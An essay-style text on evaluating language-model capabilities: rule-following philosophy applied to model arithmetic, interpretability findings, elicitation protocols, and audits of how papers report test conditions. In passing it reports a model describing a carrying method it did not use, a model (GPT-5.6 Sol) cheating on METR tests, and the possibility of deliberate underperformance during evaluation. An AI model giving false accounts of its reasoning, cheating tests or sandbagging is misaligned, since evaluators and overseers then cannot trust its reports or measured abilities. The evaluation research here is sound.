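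Adding without carrying gives 85, so the last digit is 5 with or without the carry. The rough estimate therefore has to be good enough to favor 95 over 85. It supplies what the carry would, although neither path goes through the columns as a schoolchild would. Haiku therefore doesn't use the carrying procedure, even though its answer fits ordinary addition.

When someone asks Haiku how it got 95, it describes the school method and says that it carried the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. Written working before an answer isn't always reliable either. When a Claude model worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, in its internal computation. But they found no evidence of a calculation when it claimed to have calculated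 the cosine of a large number. An evaluator should therefore check written steps against other evidence before citing them as proof that a model carries digits.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap outside arithmetic. They trained probes on a model's activations to tell whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs further processing, and whether it needs an action that changes something. Across four open models, the probes got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. The models themselves did substantially worse when asked to classify the requests. The comparison isn't quite even, because the probes learned from 1,600 labeled requests and the models saw only four examples.

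A model may contain the right information without using it in a way that extends to new cases. Barman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits, then used a probe to look for the last digit of the sum inside the model. The probe found it only 12.7% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. With a different training method that encouraged the model to represent numerical structure, the probe found it 84.8% of the time. The model's accuracy on numbers with 16 or 17 digits rose from 0.1% to about 27%, but with 18 or 19 digits it was still only 0.1%.

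### What counts as a malfunction

Suppose researchers had a complete description of the model that answers 28 to 19 + 19 with a direct prompt and 38 with a chain-of-thought prompt, and could explain how it produced both answers. Kripke would say that they still couldn't tell from the description which answer was a mistake.

He made this argument about ordinary machines, whose wires can melt and whose gears can slip. We call this a malfunction because we know what the designer wanted. But another designer might have built the same machine to use the melting wires, and then it would be working correctly. *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?* (Boghossian, 2015) quotes his conclusion that whether a machine malfunctions is "not a property of the machine itself".

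Boghossian takes a simpler example from Edward Stabler, who was responding to Kripke. A wire carries electrical pulses, and as many come out as go in. After 57 pulses, the wire breaks. It may have been computing the function that returns every number unchanged, or one that does so only up to 57. Stabler thought that physics supports the first interpretation, since the wire would have kept transmitting pulses if it had remained a conductor.

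But this treats remaining a conductor as the wire's normal condition. If someone had wanted a fuse that breaks after 57 pulses, a wire that carried a 58th would be faulty. Boghossian concludes that a machine computes a definite function only relative to a choice of normal conditions, and that this choice depends at least partly on its designer's intentions.

A language model's developers presumably want it to answer 38, so by their intentions 28 is a malfunction. That is a good enough reason to fix the model. But the standard comes from the developers, just as a test's standard comes from its answer key, so calling 28 a malfunction doesn't show that the model itself was following addition.

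Training may give a language model its own standard for working normally, which is to predict text well, but someone would still have to say which text reveals what the model means by "+". By that standard, 28 is a good answer after a page of addition homework done without carrying.

### Numbers that no test can reach

The *finitude problem* concerns numbers too long for anyone to read. However well a woman adds, she would die before she finished reading some numbers, which Boghossian calls inaccessible. A function could match addition for all the numbers she can read and give 5 for the rest. Her dispositions, even when she is rested and sober, fit this function as well as they fit addition, so they can't determine which of the two she means.

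Boghossian draws a weaker conclusion from this than Kripke's skeptic did, namely that if meaning depends only on facts we can describe without mentioning meaning or thought, then what people mean by "+" is indeterminate.

A language model can read numbers only up to a known length, because its context window limits how much text it can process at once. In Barman and colleagues' tests of recursive addition, the window was 8,192 tokens, too small for two 20,000-digit numbers even at three digits per token. Under those conditions, no prompt could distinguish addition from a function that adds shorter numbers but returns 5 for two numbers of 20,000 digits or more. With a larger window, the same problem would arise for longer numbers.

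According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Blackburn replied that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri too, although it would decay long before it got there. In the same way, the woman might be disposed to add numbers she will never be able to read. Boghossian objects that the glass could break there without being a different kind of object, whereas the woman would need mental powers that human beings don't have.

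C. B. Martin and John Heil offered a better reply, which separates the ability to add from the ability to take in large numbers. Boghossian explains the idea using a Turing machine, an abstract computer with a table of instructions and a tape to write on. A longer tape lets it work on longer numbers without any change to the table. If part of the woman's brain similarly holds a procedure for adding, that procedure would also work for numbers she will never see.

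Boghossian answers that this part of the brain will also wear out or fail at some point, so we have to ask again which rule it follows. He is right about that, but the reply he is answering works better for some adders than for others. Someone who adds column by column uses the same steps for longer numbers. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found give the reply less support, because a neuron that favors answers between 150 and 180 isn't a general procedure that would also work for larger numbers. Researchers can also give a model longer sums without changing its weights, at least up to the limit of its context window. The collapses that Barman and colleagues found suggest that many small models have no procedure for these longer sums.

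The philosopher David Lewis proposed that addition is the correct interpretation because it is a more natural function than quaddition, which does one thing for small numbers and another for large ones. Boghossian doubts that any clear notion of naturalness applies to mathematical functions as well as to physical properties. Evaluators can reasonably ignore a function that changes only at numbers no model can read, since nobody could ask a model about them. A function that changes just beyond the training length is harder to ignore, because some of the models' scores change there too.

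### What a mechanism can rule out

Kripke and Boghossian's arguments are about whether anything can single out one rule from infinitely many. Evaluators usually have only a few serious candidates, and a mechanism can help them choose if they can use it to predict what the model will do under new conditions. They can check these predictions against the model's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. This check doesn't require an answer key, so it avoids the circularity of choosing conditions by their scores.

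For example, the model that answers 28 to 19 + 19 with a direct prompt may carry but have too little computation to do it reliably, or it may add each column separately and ignore carries. In the first case, it should get some easy carries right and do worse when one carry leads to another, as in 999 + 1. In the second, it should answer 990 to 999 + 1 as reliably as it answers 28 to 19 + 19. An evaluator can check which pattern occurs without deciding what "+" ought to mean.

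The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also suggest which errors it might make. If the rough estimate is wrong, Haiku might answer 36 + 59 with 85 or 105, which both have the right last digit. Forgetting to carry could explain 85 but not 105, so a few errors like 105 would be evidence for the two paths and against the school method that Haiku describes.

Anthropic researchers could predict a specific wrong answer in another domain because they had identified a step that a Claude model really used. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first represents the fact that Dallas is in Texas, and then answers "Austin". After the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, it answered "Sacramento", as predicted.

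The evidence for arithmetic is less precise. Nikankin and colleagues could predict where accuracy would fall most when they switched off heuristics, but they didn't predict which wrong answers the model would give. They also compared 50 problems that the unaltered model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the problems it got wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons, though the researchers had thought they might have fewer. The neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer in those cases, which only roughly explains the errors.

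Nikankin and colleagues also relied on an answer key to find the mechanism, since they located the circuit using only problems that the model had answered correctly under ordinary arithmetic. This makes little difference for a model whose answers are nearly always ordinary sums. But if a model answers 28 with one prompt and 38 with another, a researcher who used carryless addition as the answer key would start from different problems and might find a different circuit. Researchers could avoid this by looking for the mechanism behind all of the model's answers, including those they consider wrong.

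Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of its findings may be artifacts of the tools. A better method could still do much to settle which rule a model follows. If researchers found that the model computes the carry for 19 + 19 and then loses it before the answer, "failed addition" would be a much better description than "carryless addition", because a carryless procedure doesn't use a carry. Kripke's skeptic could invent a rule that requires computing a carry and discarding it, but an evaluator would need evidence for that rule before taking it seriously.

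## What a best-case test allows an evaluator to claim

Most evaluators can't study a model's internal mechanism or analyze its errors in detail. They have to base their claims about the model only on scores from the prompts and settings they had time to try. A high score supports a much stronger claim than a low one.

### Why a failure shows less than a success

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can get at least 95% of a certain kind of sum right. As before, R_f(M, B) is the success rate of model M under conditions B by the standard f, and A is the set of allowed conditions. The evaluator has time to try only some of these conditions. If T is the set they try, then

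the maximum of R_f(M, B) over T ≤ the maximum of R_f(M, B) over A.

The best result found is a lower bound on the best result possible. One set of conditions with a success rate of 95% is enough to show that the model can meet the standard. To show that it can't, the evaluator would have to know that every allowed set of conditions falls short, including untried ones. If a prompt can be any string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 possible prompts.

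The inequality is about true success rates, which evaluators can only estimate from samples. Picking the highest of many scores inflates the estimate, so the best-scoring prompt needs a second test on fresh questions. The passes must also be genuine, which METR couldn't assume when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. But once a model has solved 290 of 300 fresh sums with one prompt, failures with another prompt cannot show that it is unable to solve such sums.

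Failures are easier to overturn. For example, Lampinen reversed Lakretz and colleagues' finding that language models do poorly on nested sentences by putting worked examples in the prompt. The original finding still holds for models that see only the sentences, but it no longer supports a claim about what models can do. A new harness can also overturn a failure, as when GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. According to *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, researchers have drawn hidden capabilities out of models many times, sometimes long after the models' release.

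Evaluators can still establish some negative claims. If the claim covers only four named prompts, they can try all four. Some mathematical proofs cover every prompt at once, such as those showing that a model can't solve certain problems in a single pass.

An evaluator can also draw prompts at random from a known source. Suppose they collect the ways real users ask for a sum, try 60 at random, and find none that gets the model to 95% accuracy. If 5% of the users' wordings worked, a random sample of 60 would miss them all about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of those wordings work.

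A test that finds no working wording is useful evidence about what ordinary users will elicit, but weak evidence about what someone willing to try a thousand wordings could. If 1% of wordings work, an evaluator who tries 60 at random has a 55% chance of missing them all, while someone who tries a thousand is almost certain to find one. A model might also underperform on purpose during a test, which would weaken a negative finding further.

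### What a determined misuser could obtain

Evaluators can't test a model under every condition, so they need a reason to include some conditions and exclude others. The purpose of the test often provides one. For example, to judge whether a model could help criminals break into computer networks, evaluators have to consider what those criminals could get it to do.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarizes a checklist for researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute mainly wants to avoid underestimating dangerous capabilities, and cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The checklist calls for a baseline, a pilot study and a thorough search of prompting techniques. Researchers also report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them.

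The AI Security Institute also points out that malicious users differ. Some know how to build a harness and can afford to run many copies of a model, while others can barely judge whether an answer is any good. An evaluator can test the model separately with the help each group would have, and the results may differ and both be correct.

Developers face similar demands under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission describes the Code as voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Companies that sign this chapter commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimizes the risk of missing a capability. Their elicitation must at least match what the misusers in each risk scenario could do.

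How much searching this requires depends on who the misusers are. The Code's rules against theft of a model's weights describe one kind of attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If evaluators described misusers as concretely, they would know how much effort to match. The Code says that evaluation teams need enough time, and that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. It also calls for access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal shows little about what someone could do after getting around it.

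A test should also count attempts in a way that fits the misuser. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' reports with the Code's elicitation requirement, records the use of pass@5 in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts is correct, so it suits only misusers who can pick out the right answer themselves.

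Because even a good search may miss something, companies that sign the Code also add a safety margin to their estimates. Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it scores 50% on a test, and the best score found is 42%. A margin of 10 points raises the estimate to 52%, so the company would treat the model as dangerous. The European Commission lists under-elicitation among the uncertainties the margin should account for, but says only that its size must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", and the right size can't be worked out from a search that failed to reach the threshold.

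METR (2024) proposed a way for evaluators to estimate what moderate effort could get out of a model without making all of that effort themselves. Its guidelines are for tests in which a model uses tools to work on long tasks. Evaluators use practice tasks to improve the model's prompts, tools and training, then run it on separate test tasks and sort the remaining failures by cause.

METR calls a failure *spurious* if a small fix would remove it and would also work for nearly all tasks. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions and a refusal that a little extra training would prevent. Evaluators correct such failures even on the test tasks. A *real* failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators try to remove real failures on the practice tasks, but any that occur on the test tasks count against the model. In a *tradeoff*,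 a fix for one task could cause problems on another. For instance, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less would lead to mistakes on other tasks.

An evaluator can decide which help to allow by how general it is, without considering whether the result looks right. Room for written reasoning is useful for many kinds of task, so an evaluator should provide it whether the model then answers 19 + 19 with 38 or 28. A reminder to carry is useful only for arithmetic, and METR counts a model's failure for lack of such a task-specific hint as a real failure.

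METR allows evaluators to count a run with a spurious failure, such as a refusal, as a success. A model that refused a task might have failed it anyway, so the resulting score is partly a forecast and no longer a lower bound on the model's ability. This makes sense for an evaluator who wants to avoid underestimating a danger, but it would be misleading to claim from that score that the model had done the tasks.

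At the end of the evaluation, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggests checking this later by asking another team to try. If other teams often score much higher than the first, evaluators have evidence that they need a larger safety margin. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet done a full evaluation this way.

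### What an ordinary user will get

A company that wants a model for customer service needs to know how the model will respond to customers, who don't spend weeks looking for the best prompt. The Code also requires companies that sign it to match their tests to the expected context of use, including the tools and harness the model will have.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, explains how a test's purpose should affect its design. The network consists of nine countries and the European Union, and its guidance is for outside evaluators who run automatically scored tests. It states that elicitation doesn't always mean looking for the upper limit of a model's capabilities. A test of a customer-service model should resemble real use, and average accuracy may be more informative than the best score. An evaluator comparing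 prompts needs to keep other settings fixed, but one comparing what two models can do may need a different prompt for each.

The model in the earlier example answers 28 to 19 + 19 with a direct prompt and 38 with a chain-of-thought prompt. If customers will type "19 + 19 =" into a product that replies immediately, the evaluator should report that they will get the wrong sum. The evaluator should report that the model can add if the worry is what a persistent person could do with it. How customers type and what resources a misuser has determine which conditions the test should allow, and evaluators can investigate both without looking at the model's answers.

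The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing a test's questions into separate sets, whatever the test's purpose. Evaluators use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, and typically 70% to 80% to choose prompts and settings. They keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score and don't look at them before then. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, since the number of questions matters more than the share. It also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

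### How often papers state their conditions

In *Frontier Lag* (posted May 2026, revised September), Gringras and Salahshoor audited how researchers report such tests. They searched OpenAlex, a catalog of academic literature, and collected 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. Of these, 18,574 met their criteria, which included testing at least one named model and reporting a numerical result. They focused on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and grouped papers from other fields together.

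A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read every title and abstract. It recorded which models each paper tested and whether the abstract's conclusion was about those models or about AI in general. It also looked for eight details of the test, such as the prompting strategy, the temperature and the use of tools. For the 4,766 papers with readable full text, it also searched the text for the test date and six of the settings.

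The full texts often omitted information needed to interpret a failure. Each percentage below covers only the papers to which the item applies.

| Information | Full texts that state it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| All the settings that apply | 1.2% |

The share that stated all the settings rose only from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Abstracts, which more people read, gave even less of this information. Only 2.2% of abstracts about models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on.

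Even the model's name can be too vague. In 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026, the audit recorded the strongest model as GPT-3.5 or older. Only 33 of those papers named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and most of the others said only "ChatGPT", which the audit usually treated as GPT-3.5. Papers in some leading journals report the version more often. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Ko and colleagues' audit of 159 medical papers from such journals, in which 96.9% gave the model's version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% reported whether the model had web access.

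About 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the danger of this with a hypothetical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small older model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The study's abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads either one cannot tell how limited the test was.

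The audit doesn't show that any particular paper reached a wrong conclusion. A paper that never mentions tools may not have used any, and Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any tests. They had the full text of only about a quarter of the papers, and estimate that they found roughly 60% of the relevant literature. They also relied heavily on a language model to read the papers. To check its reading, they coded a sample of papers themselves, but used another language model to settle their disagreements.

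They also measured how far the tested models were behind the best ones available, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, or about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But for most papers, they had to assume the test took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that stated a test date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

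Gringras and Salahshoor found that papers with negative conclusions tested models no further behind the best ones than papers with positive conclusions did, though they had expected a difference. But the same lag weakens a negative conclusion more. If an old model could do a task, newer and stronger models probably can too, but its failure is only weak evidence that they would fail.

### Rewriting a "cannot" claim

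Suppose two evaluators test a model on 500 random pairs of twenty-digit numbers, and the model never reaches the 95% they were looking for. They might be tempted to write:

> The model cannot add twenty-digit numbers.

Their results would support a longer claim:

Two evaluators looked for a prompt that would get the September 1 version of the model to correctly add at least 95% of random pairs of twenty-digit numbers. They allowed one answer per sum at temperature 1 and up to 10,000 tokens of reasoning, but no tools or extra training. After exploring the model's behavior on 5 sums, they spent 40 hours trying 60 prompts on another 375. No prompt reached 95%. With the best prompt, the model then solved 74 of 120 new sums, or 62% (95% confidence interval: 53% to 70%).

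The numbers are invented, but each detail affects what a reader can conclude. The standard is ordinary addition with a threshold of 95%, and someone who needed only half the sums to be right would call the same result a success. The inputs are twenty-digit numbers written in digits, so the claim doesn't extend to shorter sums or ones written in words. The conditions exclude a calculator, which might have produced a perfect score. A reader can judge from the 60 prompts and 40 hours how easily someone else might do better. The last 120 sums were new, so the score on them also supports the positive claim that the model probably gets more than half of such sums right under these conditions.

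If another team later finds a prompt with which the model gets 99% of these sums right under the same conditions, their result will show that the short claim was always false. The longer claim will still be true, and the new team will be able to see which prompts the first evaluators missed.
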